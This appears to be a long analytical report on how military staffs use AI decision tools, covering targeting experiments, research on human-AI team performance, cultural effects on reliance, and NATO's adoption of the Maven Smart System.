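Accounts of DASH 2 disagree about how many more options the software produced than people did. One account puts it at 30 times as many. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude recalled that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes, which is only about three times as many. He may have been describing a different tool or a different way of counting.

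Claude also acknowledged that some of the software's options were unworkable. For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy skies. This is consistent with the official finding that software and people were about equally accurate, since people make mistakes too. But a crew that receives more options also has more bad ones to find.

The Department of War reported that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If an officer spent ten seconds on each, checking the options for one problem would take 50 minutes, about three times as long as Claude's human crews needed to devise their own. The software would therefore have to rank the options, and the officer would look at the top few. The ranking would then matter more than the total, because the officer wouldn't see a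 good option ranked 200th.

Whether the crews accepted the tools is much less clear. Henley describes the evidence of their positive response to DASH 1 as anecdotal. In her account of DASH 3, she writes that trust steadily increased, citing the recollections of Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic and came to see the software's "80% solutions" as a good starting point. Nguyen's experience is believable, but it doesn't show how much the group as a whole trusted the software. According to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, the crews included both junior and experienced operators, so their views may well have differed.

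The Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on workload and teamwork during DASH 2. A photograph in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) shows the laboratory's specialists analysing workload data at another DASH experiment in July 2026. The Air Force has not published those results or any measure of acceptance. Low workload alone would not show acceptance, because an officer can find a tool easy to use and still not want it. A better test would add a scenario in which crews could leave the software switched off. The War Zone describes a test by the US defence research agency DARPA in which a pilot left the AI in his cockpit switched off because he thought it would endanger him.

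### Do people and AI perform better together?

To find out whether a team of people and AI is worth having, a researcher needs to measure the people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that did this. They call an improvement over people alone *augmentation*, and an improvement over both people alone and AI alone *synergy*.

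They compared results from different tasks with a statistic called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *c* × (average score together − average comparison score) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and *c* is a small correction for experiments with few participants. On average, the experiments found augmentation, meaning that people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). They did not find synergy, because people with AI did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

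People working with an AI usually did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study that used an AI with 73 per cent accuracy on two different tasks. At identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better by always following the AI. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. If no drone is available, the boat analyst is in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews.

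Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people without it. But people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35), although this figure comes from a much smaller set of 171 comparisons.

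Results were better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. A planning staff might use software to calculate sailing times while officers judge how the militia will react. The analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement, because the experiments that did so may have differed in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate parts of the task in advance, and the effect was not statistically significant.

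The way people interact with AI may also matter. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time, and the language model GPT-4o alone was right 71 per cent of the time. Talking with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, to roughly 80 per cent, which was better than either achieved alone. People improved even on questions that GPT-4o could not solve by itself.

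Riedl and Weidmann found very different results in a second set of experiments, in which 1,621 people received fixed AI advice with an explanation but could not reply. People did worse than they would have alone on every question the AI got wrong. This comparison suggests that officers should be able to question a planning tool, as the staff did in the wargame, and not just receive a recommendation. But the two sets of experiments used different tasks and AI systems, so conversation may not explain the whole difference.

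They also found that solving problems alone and solving them with AI take somewhat different skills. People got more from the AI if they were better at working out what information it had, although they were no better at solving the problems alone. This skill resembles knowing which colleague to ask. The best planner in a headquarters may therefore not be the best person to operate the tool. The finding may also help to explain why enthusiasm was not enough for the Marines.

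Few of these experiments involved several people working with an AI. One exception is *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a large field experiment in which 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on new products alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. A short-handed headquarters that replaced a second planner with software would still need someone to make the commitments that the planner makes on behalf of a staff branch, such as promising trucks for Thursday.

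### Is the tool a teammate?

Air Force officials call the DASH software "digital teammates". Some researchers object that this term may lead people to expect human understanding or loyalty from a machine, and they prefer to call AI a tool or "supertool". Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues argue in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023) that this objection often confuses how people see a machine with how they work with it. For example, an officer may write "please" to a language model and still regard it as an object.

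Cohen and colleagues use *teamness* to mean the degree to which people and AI depend on one another to produce results that nobody can divide into separate contributions. By this definition, the wargame staff and their model showed some teamness when their exchange exposed the hidden assumption. The boat analyst who only accepts or rejects a label shows very little. The idea is useful because it lets researchers study the exchange without deciding whether the software counts as a colleague.

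"Tool" still seems a better word than "teammate" for an AI model in a headquarters. Riedl and Weidmann suggest that people adapt to current models, but the models do not yet adapt to people in the same way. Also, even if a model could restate the mission and every task perfectly in a back brief, the commander could not hold it responsible for carrying them out.

There is little evidence on whether the word itself changes how well people work. In another part of the Gap experiment, Farach and colleagues trained some employees to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" and gave others ordinary technical training. Their individual documents scored an average of 18.1 and 17.3 out of 20, respectively, but the difference was not statistically significant. More of the first group got full marks, but the researchers chose that comparison after seeing the results, and more than half of that group handed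 in nothing.

Word choice can also distort research on trust. If a questionnaire asks battle managers how much they trust "the team", some may include the software and others may think only of the people. Telling them to include the software could make them see it as more of a teammate. Asking about the people and the software separately would be clearer.

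## How much do national and military cultures matter?

National culture probably has some influence on how far people rely on AI decision tools, but the measured effects are small compared with the differences between people from the same country. In the most detailed experiment, students in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey accepted a machine's advice at different rates, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the machine also showed them the problem it was solving. Students at military academies differ from country to country about as much as civilians do, but nobody seems to have measured whether this changes how they use AI tools as officers.

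### How culture could affect reliance

Culture here means a group's shared values, beliefs and habits. Suppose the evacuation headquarters has officers from several countries, and its tool rates the road to the border as safe. A captain has just read a report of a roadblock on that road, but her colonel has already praised the tool's rating.

In some armed forces she would interrupt him. In others, juniors rarely correct a senior officer in public, so she may say nothing, and the headquarters relies on advice she doesn't believe. Deference gives more weight to the senior officer's opinion of the tool, whether good or bad. If the colonel had dismissed the tool, the same habit might have stopped her from defending a correct rating.

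Staff may find it easier to contradict software than a colonel, because they don't risk offending someone who writes their evaluation reports. That advantage disappears if everyone knows the colonel brought the tool into the headquarters.

A dislike of uncertainty could also make an officer either more or less willing to use an AI tool. The officer might welcome a definite rating, or might refuse to use it because nobody can explain where it came from. Cummings-Koether, Durner and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cite research suggesting that people in cultures that avoid uncertainty prefer predictable, rule-based AI to opaque or probabilistic systems.

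Norms about admitting error affect what a staff learns after a bad decision. If a convoy takes a route the AI tool recommended and runs into a roadblock, an officer who expects punishment for following bad advice has a reason to blame the drivers. If the officer does so, the next shift won't learn that the tool was wrong and will trust it as much as before.

### Hofstede's dimensions and their critics

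Much of this research uses the vocabulary of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist. He analysed surveys of IBM employees from around 1970 and gave each country a score on four dimensions, to which he later added two. Three of them are especially relevant to a staff:

- **Power distance** is how far people accept that those in power should decide and that others should not question them.
- **Individualism** is how far people put their own views and goals ahead of the group's. Its opposite is collectivism.
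- **Uncertainty avoidance** is how much people need certainty before they act or change their minds.

In *Cultural Aspects of Information Sharing and Collaboration*, Houston and Eshelman-Haynes (2011) used these dimensions to explain the results of an experiment by Finland, Sweden, Singapore and NATO. Teams of maritime specialists had to identify a terrorist ship among four suspects by combining information from three sea areas. One of two teams responsible for the Mediterranean found the ship. In the other, requests went up the chain of command, and operators withheld information they thought irrelevant.

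Houston and Eshelman-Haynes think power distance affected the second team. But the successful team had orders to share everything and training in how to consider its partners' needs, while the other team had orders to share "as necessary" and no such training. These differences could explain the result even if culture had no effect.

Critics have attacked both Hofstede's data and the way people use it. The management scholar Brendan McSweeney argued in 2002 that employees of one company could not represent a whole nation, and pointed out that some countries had fewer than 200 respondents. The data is also old. In 2011, Houston and Eshelman-Haynes still relied on charts from 1980, before many of today's staff officers were born.

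The most serious error is to treat a national average as a fact about a person. A chief of staff cannot predict from Turkey's fairly high score for power distance whether the Turkish major at the next desk will challenge the tool. Hofstede warned against using his scores this way.

A pattern among countries may not hold among individual people. Houston and Eshelman-Haynes repeat a finding that countries with high power distance have about two and a half times as many airline accidents as those with low power distance. This does not show that deferential pilots crash more often, because countries with high power distance also tend to be poorer and so may have older aircraft and worse-equipped airports.

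### How to judge the size of a cultural effect

One useful measure is the share of all the variation in a group of people that lies between countries. Suppose officers from many countries rate their trust in a tool from 0 to 1. The national averages have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the officers within each country have a standard deviation of 0.20. These numbers are invented. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the share between countries is

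0.05² / (0.05² + 0.20²) = 0.0025 / 0.0425 ≈ 0.06

About 6 per cent of the variance in officers' trust lies between countries, and the rest lies between officers from the same country. Guessing each officer's trust from the overall average would give a typical error of 0.206, and knowing the officer's nationality would reduce it only to 0.200.

One country's average trust score might be 0.05 above the overall average and another's 0.05 below it. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen officer from the first country will trust the tool more than one from the second about 64 per cent of the time. If nationality made no difference, the figure would be 50 per cent.

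Groups are more predictable than individuals. The average of 30 officers from the first country would be higher than the average of 30 from the second about 97 per cent of the time. A cultural effect of this size would barely help predict what one major will do, but it could matter to someone designing a course for an entire army.

### Drone routes in three countries

The clearest evidence on culture and reliance comes from Chien, Lewis and colleagues, in *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use* (2020). They grouped countries by typical behaviour rather than by Hofstede's dimensions, which they think predict attitudes better than actions. They class the United States as a "dignity" culture, where people tend to trust others until they have a reason not to. Taiwan is a "face" culture in their scheme, where self-worth depends on a person's place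 in a stable hierarchy, so people might accept advice from an authoritative source without understanding it. Turkey is an "honour" culture, where people guard against others taking advantage of them and are slow to trust.

The researchers recruited 120 university students in each country. Each student directed five simulated drones in two ten-minute sessions, attacking targets while keeping the drones away from one another and from hazards. The drones moved twice as fast in one session as in the other. Students had one of four versions of the software:

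1. no help in spotting conflicts between routes;
2. highlighting, which marked a predicted conflict on the map and left the student to plot a new route;
3. a planner, which offered a new route without marking the conflict;
4. both the highlighting and the planner.

About one alert in ten was false, and students knew the software could make mistakes. With the planner, they could accept the new route with one click, plot their own or do nothing.

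Chien and colleagues do not give effect sizes for the differences between countries, but we can calculate them from the test statistics. For trust before the task, *F*(2, 357) = 16.225, so the share of variance linked to country is (16.225 × 2) / (16.225 × 2 + 357), or about 8 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for the other measures, after setting aside the other factors in each analysis.

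| Measure | Differences between countries | Share of variance linked to country |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in decision aids before the task | United States highest, Turkey lowest | 8% |
| Trust in the software after using it | United States and Taiwan above Turkey | 5% |
| Acceptance of new routes, with or without highlighting | Taiwan above the other two | 3% |
| Acceptance of new routes without highlighting | Taiwan above the other two | 8% |

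Highlighting the conflict accounted for about 8 per cent of the variance in acceptance, nearly three times as much as country did. American and Turkish students accepted an average of 5.5 routes when the planner gave no reason and 13.2 when it highlighted the conflict. The Taiwanese averages were 11.3 and 14.7. With highlighting, acceptance no longer differed significantly between the three countries, although Turkish students still reported less trust. A designer who wants people from different countries to use a tool may therefore achieve more by showing the basis for its advice than by adapting it to each culture.

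Trust also mattered less when students could see the conflict. The correlation between students' trust in the software and how many of its routes they accepted was 0.30 without highlighting and 0.09 with it. Without highlighting, the correlation was 0.44 in Turkey, 0.27 in the United States and 0.17 in Taiwan, but each group had only about 30 students, so these differences could be due to chance.

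Chien and colleagues describe the Taiwanese students' readiness to accept unexplained routes as automation bias, but the label doesn't fit well because the planner's routes always avoided the conflict. A student who accepted every route would have prevented all collisions between drones, though with a few unnecessary detours. That was the best policy, and the Taiwanese students came closest to it. The same habit would have served them badly with an unreliable planner, but the experiment did not include one.

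The statistical tests are also less secure than they look. Their degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis of acceptance treated each student's two sessions as if they came from two different people. In the worst case, if every student behaved identically in both sessions, the overall difference in acceptance between countries would not be significant at the 5 per cent level, although the difference without highlighting would remain significant.

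Chien and colleagues chose the three countries because they expected them to differ, so the shares in the table are probably higher than they would be for more similar countries.

### What nine countries add

Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft-identification experiment had a much larger sample, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Horowitz and Kahn do not report how often people in each country switched their answers, so readers cannot compare the countries on this measure. Their statistical model gives every country its own baseline so that national differences do not distort the effects of knowledge and confidence.

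Country can still account for no more than 1.5 per cent of the variance in whether people switched in rounds with AI advice. That is how much the whole model explains, and the model also includes age, gender, education, practice score, the difficulty of the round and how well tested the adviser was.

National averages could still differ noticeably under this ceiling. A single decision is noisy, because the same person may switch in one round and not in the next. People switched about 23 per cent of the time overall, so a share of 1.5 per cent would allow national rates to have a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Some countries could then have a rate of 18 per cent and others 28 per cent.

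Country-by-country figures would need careful reading because the samples from China and Russia included only urban adults. The polling companies also differed, with one surveying the United States and Russia and another surveying the other seven countries.

Newer international research is mostly about attitudes. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) found that how democratic a country is was related to how far its people accept AI, even after controlling for individualism and collectivism. Democracy also accounted for part of the higher acceptance of AI in emerging countries. Some apparent cultural differences may therefore be effects of political institutions.

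Cummings-Koether and colleagues surveyed people of nine nationalities and concluded that cultural factors, particularly language and age, significantly affect AI adoption. But they had only 21 participants, eight of them German, so most of the other nationalities must have had only one or two. A sample this small cannot separate the effect of nationality from that of individual personality, and age is not a cultural difference between nations.

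### Other explanations for national differences

Differences between countries may have causes other than culture. In the drone experiment, the Taiwanese students averaged 30.5 hours of computer use a week, the Americans 25.3 and the Turks 17.7. Acceptance of the unexplained routes followed the same order. Turkish students also had more collisions between drones when working without the software's help, which suggests that they found the task harder. The American students were studying information science, and the others business. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out the influence of such differences in background.

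Language is another possible explanation. An officer reading a tool's output in a second language may accept a mistake that a fluent compatriot would catch, because checking the details takes too long. Translation can also affect questionnaires. *Cross-Country Validation of a Cultural Scale in Measuring Trust in Automation* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) found that its trust questionnaire was reliable in American, German, Taiwanese and Turkish samples, but "agree strongly" may still be a stronger statement in one language than in another. Counting how often people click to accept a route avoids this problem.

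People may also object to where a tool comes from. An American company makes NATO's version of Maven, so a European officer who worries about depending on American suppliers might resist it even while trusting software in general. Neither Chien and colleagues nor Horowitz and Kahn varied the country that built the software. Lushenko varied which other country used a technology and found no effect on officers' trust. But an officer might care more about who can switch a system off than about who else uses it.

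To separate these explanations, researchers could compare officers from two countries who have similar experience with AI and let each work in their first language. They could then tell a random half of each group that the tool came from abroad.

### Do officers resemble their compatriots or one another?

In *Value Orientations in Military Academies*, Soeters (1997) compared student officers from 13 countries. He found that they differed between countries as much as civilians did, even though armed forces everywhere have ranks, uniforms and orders. He also found an international military culture that was more bureaucratic and institutional than civilian life.

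These findings are compatible. Suppose civilians in two countries score 30 and 60 on a scale of respect for rules, and student officers in the same countries score 45 and 75. Both groups of officers score 15 points above their own civilians, which is the shared military culture, but they still differ from each other by 30 points, as the civilians do. The actual pattern was less regular, since Soeters found that some countries' academies were far more bureaucratic and institutional than others.

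*Value Orientations and Political Attitudes among Future Military and Civilian Elites* (2007) offers similar evidence from another survey across 13 countries. On values such as tradition versus modernity and left versus right, differences between countries were mostly larger than differences between military and civilian students. On these measures, student officers seem to resemble civilian students at home more than student officers abroad. But neither study measured reliance on software, and values are only a rough guide to behaviour. The students Soeters surveyed are now about 50, old enough to be colonels and generals, and decades of service may have changed them.

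It is unclear how much of the shared military culture comes from training, since armed forces may simply attract people who already hold certain values. *Are Soldiers as a Special Community?* (2013), an article in a Taiwanese defence journal, describes research by Priest and Beach at West Point. New cadets scored higher on every value in the study than new students at ordinary universities, but their scores tended to fall over four years of military education. This fits selection better than the idea that academies steadily make people more military.

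Officers in the same academy also differ. Brænder and Holsting (2022) surveyed Danish army cadets in *The Power of Experience?* and found that support for authoritarian leadership varied with their backgrounds. Cadets who had been non-commissioned officers knew the army's norms best, but did not give authoritarian values the extra weight one might expect. A multinational headquarters that treats all Danish officers as alike would miss these differences.

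### Services and staff branches

Armies, navies and air forces have their own habits, and so do communities within them, such as special operations and intelligence. In the ship experiment, Houston and Eshelman-Haynes observed that adding a civilian to a team made its junior members more willing to offer alternative assessments and its senior member more willing to consider them. In that team, the difference between civilian and military habits mattered more than nationality.

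Air defence incidents in the US Army and Navy, which illustrate how services use automation, are one of three case studies in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). In 2003, failures involving the Army's Patriot missile system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to errors in the automated system and partly to an established practice of defaulting to its automated settings. In 1988, the Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

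A few incidents 15 years apart, with different equipment and crews, are not enough to show that the Army trusts machines too much and the Navy too little. However, the Patriot case suggests that a service can build reliance on machines into its procedures, in which case an individual operator's attitude may make little difference.

Branches of a staff might differ for similar reasons. Intelligence officers learn to grade sources and state how confident they are, while operations officers often have to act before the evidence is complete. An intelligence officer might want to know which reports support a threat assessment, and an operations officer might care more about getting it in time to act. The five German officers who asked for traceability all worked in intelligence, which fits this idea, but the researchers interviewed no operations officers for comparison. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin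 call for experiments with officers from other branches of the military, non-commissioned officers and people later in their careers.

### Does understanding other cultures make staffs accept AI?

Nobody appears to have tested whether cross-cultural understanding causes military staffs to accept AI. The students in the drone experiment and the adults in the nine-country survey worked alone, so they had no foreign colleagues to understand. Soeters measured people's values, not their use of tools. Houston and Eshelman-Haynes report that some teams in the ship experiment trusted information more when it came from people of a similar culture or from automated systems, but do not report whether understanding other cultures changed this.

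Such understanding could plausibly improve how a staff uses a tool. A planner who knows that a foreign colleague's "perhaps we could look at this again" is a serious objection may go back and check the report of the roadblock. But the planner would then rely less on the tool's rating of the road and might think less of the tool. Officers who understand one another better could therefore make fewer mistakes with AI without becoming more willing to accept it.

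## What happens when a multinational headquarters shares one tool?

When allied officers share an AI decision tool, they gain a common place to put information, but they still have to agree on what it means and who may see it. The largest test so far is NATO's version of the Maven Smart System, which the alliance bought in 2025 and declared fully operational in June 2026. A study published a month earlier found that civil-military cooperation staff used Maven mainly for presentations.

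### How NATO acquired Maven

Allied Command Operations, whose top headquarters is SHAPE in Mons, Belgium, plans and runs NATO's operations. On 25 March 2025, the NATO Communications and Information Agency and Palantir finalised the purchase of a version of Maven for this command. According to the agency's announcement, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the purchase took only six months from the first statement of requirements, making it one of the fastest in NATO's history. The agency expected staff to start using Maven within another 30 days.

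NATO moved so quickly partly because it did not hold a competition. A SHAPE representative told the defence publisher Janes (2025) that the allies had agreed to buy from Palantir alone and that Maven was already used in nine NATO countries. The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir's War AI, NATO Says* reports that Admiral Vandier, a senior NATO commander, later defended the choice, saying that a product the United States already used was the fastest way to meet urgent needs.

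Staff first used Maven in an exercise, Steadfast Deterrence, in May 2025. That August, the Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, which directs NATO's largest exercises, hosted training for more than 100 people, with one version for ordinary users and another for developers (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025). Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs NATO's Task Force Maven, said the command's first real test of the system would be Steadfast Duel, an exercise later that year.

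Steadfast Deterrence 2026 ended on 13 May 2026 and involved about 8,000 people. The Joint Warfare Centre (2026) announced afterwards that every headquarters in Allied Command Operations was now using Maven. The nearly 550 users at the centre were running the exercise, and Maven helped them write its events and automate the opposing side's responses. Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) also presents Maven as a workbench for the teams that build exercises. A planner may not know that an assessment is wrong, and so may not replace it the way an exercise writer can replace an implausible enemy attack.

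### What full operational capability certifies

NATO's Maven Smart System reached a technical milestone on 22 June 2026. Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), a story from SHAPE's website, uses the word "technical", which other accounts omit. On 26 June, the communications agency's acting chief operating officer wrote to SHAPE's vice chief of staff that Maven had met all of the command's requirements. Separately, NATO's Security Accreditation Board cleared it to run on the alliance's classified network. David said this allowed staff to use it for "everything, including exercises, missions, and activities". SHAPE issued its press release on 30 June and the Joint Warfare Centre carried the story on 12 August, which may be why Smith's article in Military Strategy Magazine dates the declaration to August.

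The agency that bought Maven confirmed that the system met the command's requirements, and a board confirmed that it protected secrets well enough. Neither decision required anyone to show that a major in Naples would be able or willing to use Maven to find the weak point in an assessment. The announcement does not list the requirements, so outsiders cannot tell whether any concerned the accuracy of the system's output.

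The declaration also came before the rollout was complete. SHAPE described it as opening the way for further use across the subordinate headquarters, although the Joint Warfare Centre had reported in May that all of those headquarters already used Maven. Both statements can be true, because a headquarters can use a system in an exercise before all its branches have working accounts.

### The Centre of Excellence study

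The best public evidence of what staff did with Maven comes from *NATO CIMIC Analysis and Assessment Capability* (De Martin, 2026), a study by NATO's Civil-Military Cooperation Centre of Excellence. It examined how staff analyse the civilian side of an operation, such as whether a town has clean water. The centre had developed a method for this work, and NATO introduced it in 2020. Staff decide what they need to know, collect information, process it and pass on the result. They are expected to use structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for testing a judgement, such as comparing the evidence for rival explanations.

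De Martin used 28 survey responses, 36 interviews and direct observation from three exercises.

| Exercise | Level and participants | Survey responses | Interviews | Use of structured techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadfast Deterrence 2025 | Strategic: civil-military branch (J9) at SHAPE | 8 | 9 | 2 of 8 analysts, informally |
| Steadfast Deterrence 2026 | Operational: J9 at Joint Force Command Naples | None | 9 | None |
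| Joint Cooperation Exercise 2025 | Tactical: civil-military and other staff from 22 nations | 20 | 18 | 4 of 12 who answered |

She concluded that the method was sound but that staff could not yet use it properly at any level. They had too little time, and one participant said that "an 80% correct solution is better than no solution". Eleven of the 20 people who answered the tactical survey had no training in analysis, and only five had taken the centre's course. In Naples, most of the branch's analysis depended on one civilian. The centre was evaluating its own method, so its favourable verdict deserves some caution, while its unflattering findings are easier to believe.

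At both SHAPE and Naples, staff described Maven as more of an advanced presentation platform than an analytical tool. Some people in Naples had trouble getting access, and the branch used email, OneNote and Maven side by side. One participant called Maven "not functional", which is a complaint about the tool, but also compared it to "having a Ferrari but no driving licence", which suggests a problem with the users. De Martin cites both kinds of problem, listing unclear functions, poor access and insufficient training. She thinks the deeper problem is the data. Staff had plenty of reports, but few that anyone had checked and put into a consistent form, so even a skilled user would have had little to analyse.

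Using Maven for presentations may have been a sensible response, but it could mislead the audience. Suppose an analyst in the evacuation headquarters concludes from three emails that the port district is short of water, and colours it amber on the Maven map. A commander who sees the map may trust the rating because he assumes that software compared hundreds of reports to produce it, when Maven only displayed the colour the analyst chose.

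De Martin was studying the method, so her evidence on Maven is incidental. She does not say how many people criticised Maven. Civil-military staff are only one branch, so intelligence or targeting officers may have found it more useful. Naples is only one of NATO's three joint force commands, and the other two work differently. Few commanders or intelligence officers, who receive the analysis, took part.

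All the data also come from before the June declaration. De Martin dates the three exercises to 2025, but the Joint Warfare Centre's dates put the main phase of Steadfast Deterrence 2026 in the month her report came out. Whichever is right, access may have improved since then.

### One map, several meanings

The sharpest differences between nations appeared in the tactical exercise. De Martin writes that the Netherlands, Canada, the United States and Britain actively supported analytical approaches, while most other countries did not apply them systematically. Elsewhere she credits the Netherlands, Canada, Britain and Germany with notably better results. The lists do not match, and the 38 survey responses and interviews from 22 nations average fewer than two per nation, so they are a poor basis for ranking countries. As with national culture generally, a chief of staff would learn more by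 asking each officer about their training.

The evidence for differences in reporting is stronger. Brigades used three different templates for their reports to division. At SHAPE, decision-makers complained that staff used colour-coded scales without defining the thresholds between colours.

A shared tool could make this problem harder to notice. Suppose three brigades each report on a different district, and 20 per cent of households lack water in each one. The first brigade marks a district red at 15 per cent, the second marks it amber at 15 and red at 40, and the third leaves it green until 25. The shared map then shows one red, one amber and one green district, and a planner sends all the water tankers to the red one. Three reports in different formats might have prompted somebody to ask what the colours meant.

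De Martin also lists language as a barrier in the tactical exercise but does not describe particular misunderstandings. One possible example involves the German *eventuell* and the French *éventuellement*, which mean "possibly". An officer thinking in either language may write that the militia will "eventually" close the bridge. A fluent colleague might check what the officer meant, but a language model that summarises two hundred reports could turn the mistake into a firm forecast, and nobody would see the original sentence unless they traced it.

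Countries also differed in how willing they were to share data. Even within a headquarters, the intelligence branch did not consistently provide assessments that the civil-military branch could use. One participant warned that AI is "a risk amplifier" if people feed it the wrong sources and then believe its output is objective.

### Task Force Maven's account

The people who run the programme describe it as a great success. In June 2026, shortly before the declaration, David told a conference in Brussels that his team had connected 15 systems to Maven in less than a year. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) reports that users had built nearly 50 applications on it and that he expected hundreds of people to be building software by the end of the year. After the declaration he said Maven had more than 10,000 users, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO's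 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*.

David, who directs the programme, attributes much of the criticism of Maven to misinformation and told the conference that "there's nothing negative about it", so he is not the best source on its faults. But his figures do not contradict De Martin's findings, because a member of the Naples staff who opened Maven only to make a slide would presumably still count as a user.

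Task Force Maven was too small to train every new arrival in person at a headquarters whose staff keeps rotating. It had eight people, or one for every 1,250 users, and David planned to double it. Palantir's engineers and specialists at other headquarters also help, so the real ratio is better. Vice Admiral Morley gave a more modest assessment when Maven had reached SHAPE and the joint headquarters at Brunssum in the Netherlands. Janes quoted him as saying, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us."

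### What allies will let one another see

An officer may trust both Maven and the colleague beside her but be unable to show him a report because her government forbids it. Countries attach conditions to the intelligence they give NATO, limiting who may receive it and how recipients may use it.

Maven can enforce some of these conditions automatically. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, gave SIGNAL Media the example of a commercial image that a country marks "not for targeting". A tag in the file keeps the image out of the targeting part of the system. Janes reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) that Maven complies with two NATO standards, STANAG 4774 and 4778, which cover how to write a security label and how to bind it to the data. A government might share more if it believed that software would enforce its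 conditions, but nobody seems to have published figures on whether any has.

Such tags protect the supplier of the information, but they can leave the user unable to tell missing information from a negative finding. Suppose five countries are watching the harbour and each has a 30 per cent chance of spotting a hidden launcher. If their chances are independent and they all share, the headquarters finds the launcher 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If two keep their reports to themselves, the figure falls to 66 per cent (1 − 0.7³). In either case, a miss appears on the map as an empty harbour. Calibrating trust is already hard when a tool's reliability is constant, and it would be harder here because the reliability would depend on which allies had agreed to share that day.

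Two officers with different permissions could also ask Maven the same question and get different answers. Unless Maven showed that it had left something out, each might conclude that the other had misread the screen.

### Dependence on an American supplier

European governments also worry about relying on an American company for software their commanders may need in a war, and the better Maven works, the more they would lose if it stopped.

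In October 2026, Ukraine accused Washington of slowing Starshield, the military counterpart of the Starlink satellite network, according to *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (Fox and Lion, 2026). Palantir then said that neither it nor the US government could remotely switch off the Maven system that NATO uses (*Palantir garante que a NATO não pode ser desligada dos seus sistemas*, Gonçalves, 2026). David similarly argues that NATO owns the data, keeps it on its own servers and controls every software update.

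These are good answers to the fear of a sudden shutdown, but they are less reassuring about a slow decline, because Palantir's engineers supply the software. If the US government forbade them to work for NATO, Maven would presumably still run the next day. But NATO's power to refuse updates does not give it the people to write them, so it would have to find somebody else to repair the next security flaw.

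Governments have responded to the same worry in different ways. Desmarais (2026), in *Why are European governments reevaluating their agreements with US defence tech contractor*, quotes Thomas Daum, the head of Germany's cyber defence, as saying that giving industry staff access to the national database is "simply inconceivable" at present. Denmark signed a seven-year deal that included Maven and later began looking for local replacements. Britain's Ministry of Defence has a three-year, £240 million contract with Palantir. Siebold, Loeve and colleagues (2026), in *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*, reported in November that defence ministries were still trying to reduce their reliance on the company.

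The Dutch have gone furthest in setting a date for an alternative to Palantir. In June 2026 Derk Boswijk, the state secretary for defence, promised one within two years. The House of Representatives had adopted a motion in October 2025 to make the government independent of Palantir, but set no deadline. In the motion, *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s.* (Six Dijkstra, Kathmann and colleagues, 2025), the House asked ministers to demand open source code, argue for open standards in NATO, and buy or develop full alternatives. Parties as far apart as the Socialists and the far-right Forum for Democracy voted for it (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Nederlandse Digitaliseringsstrategie*).

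Boswijk explained the plan a week after NATO's declaration, in the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026). He expects the core of a European system to be working by mid-2028. The Dutch forces will keep Palantir's software until then because it is so useful. Palantir employees may enter the network only if they are Dutch citizens with security clearance. They see information about the data, such as catalogues and usage statistics, and take no part in operations or exercises. All the data stays in the Netherlands.

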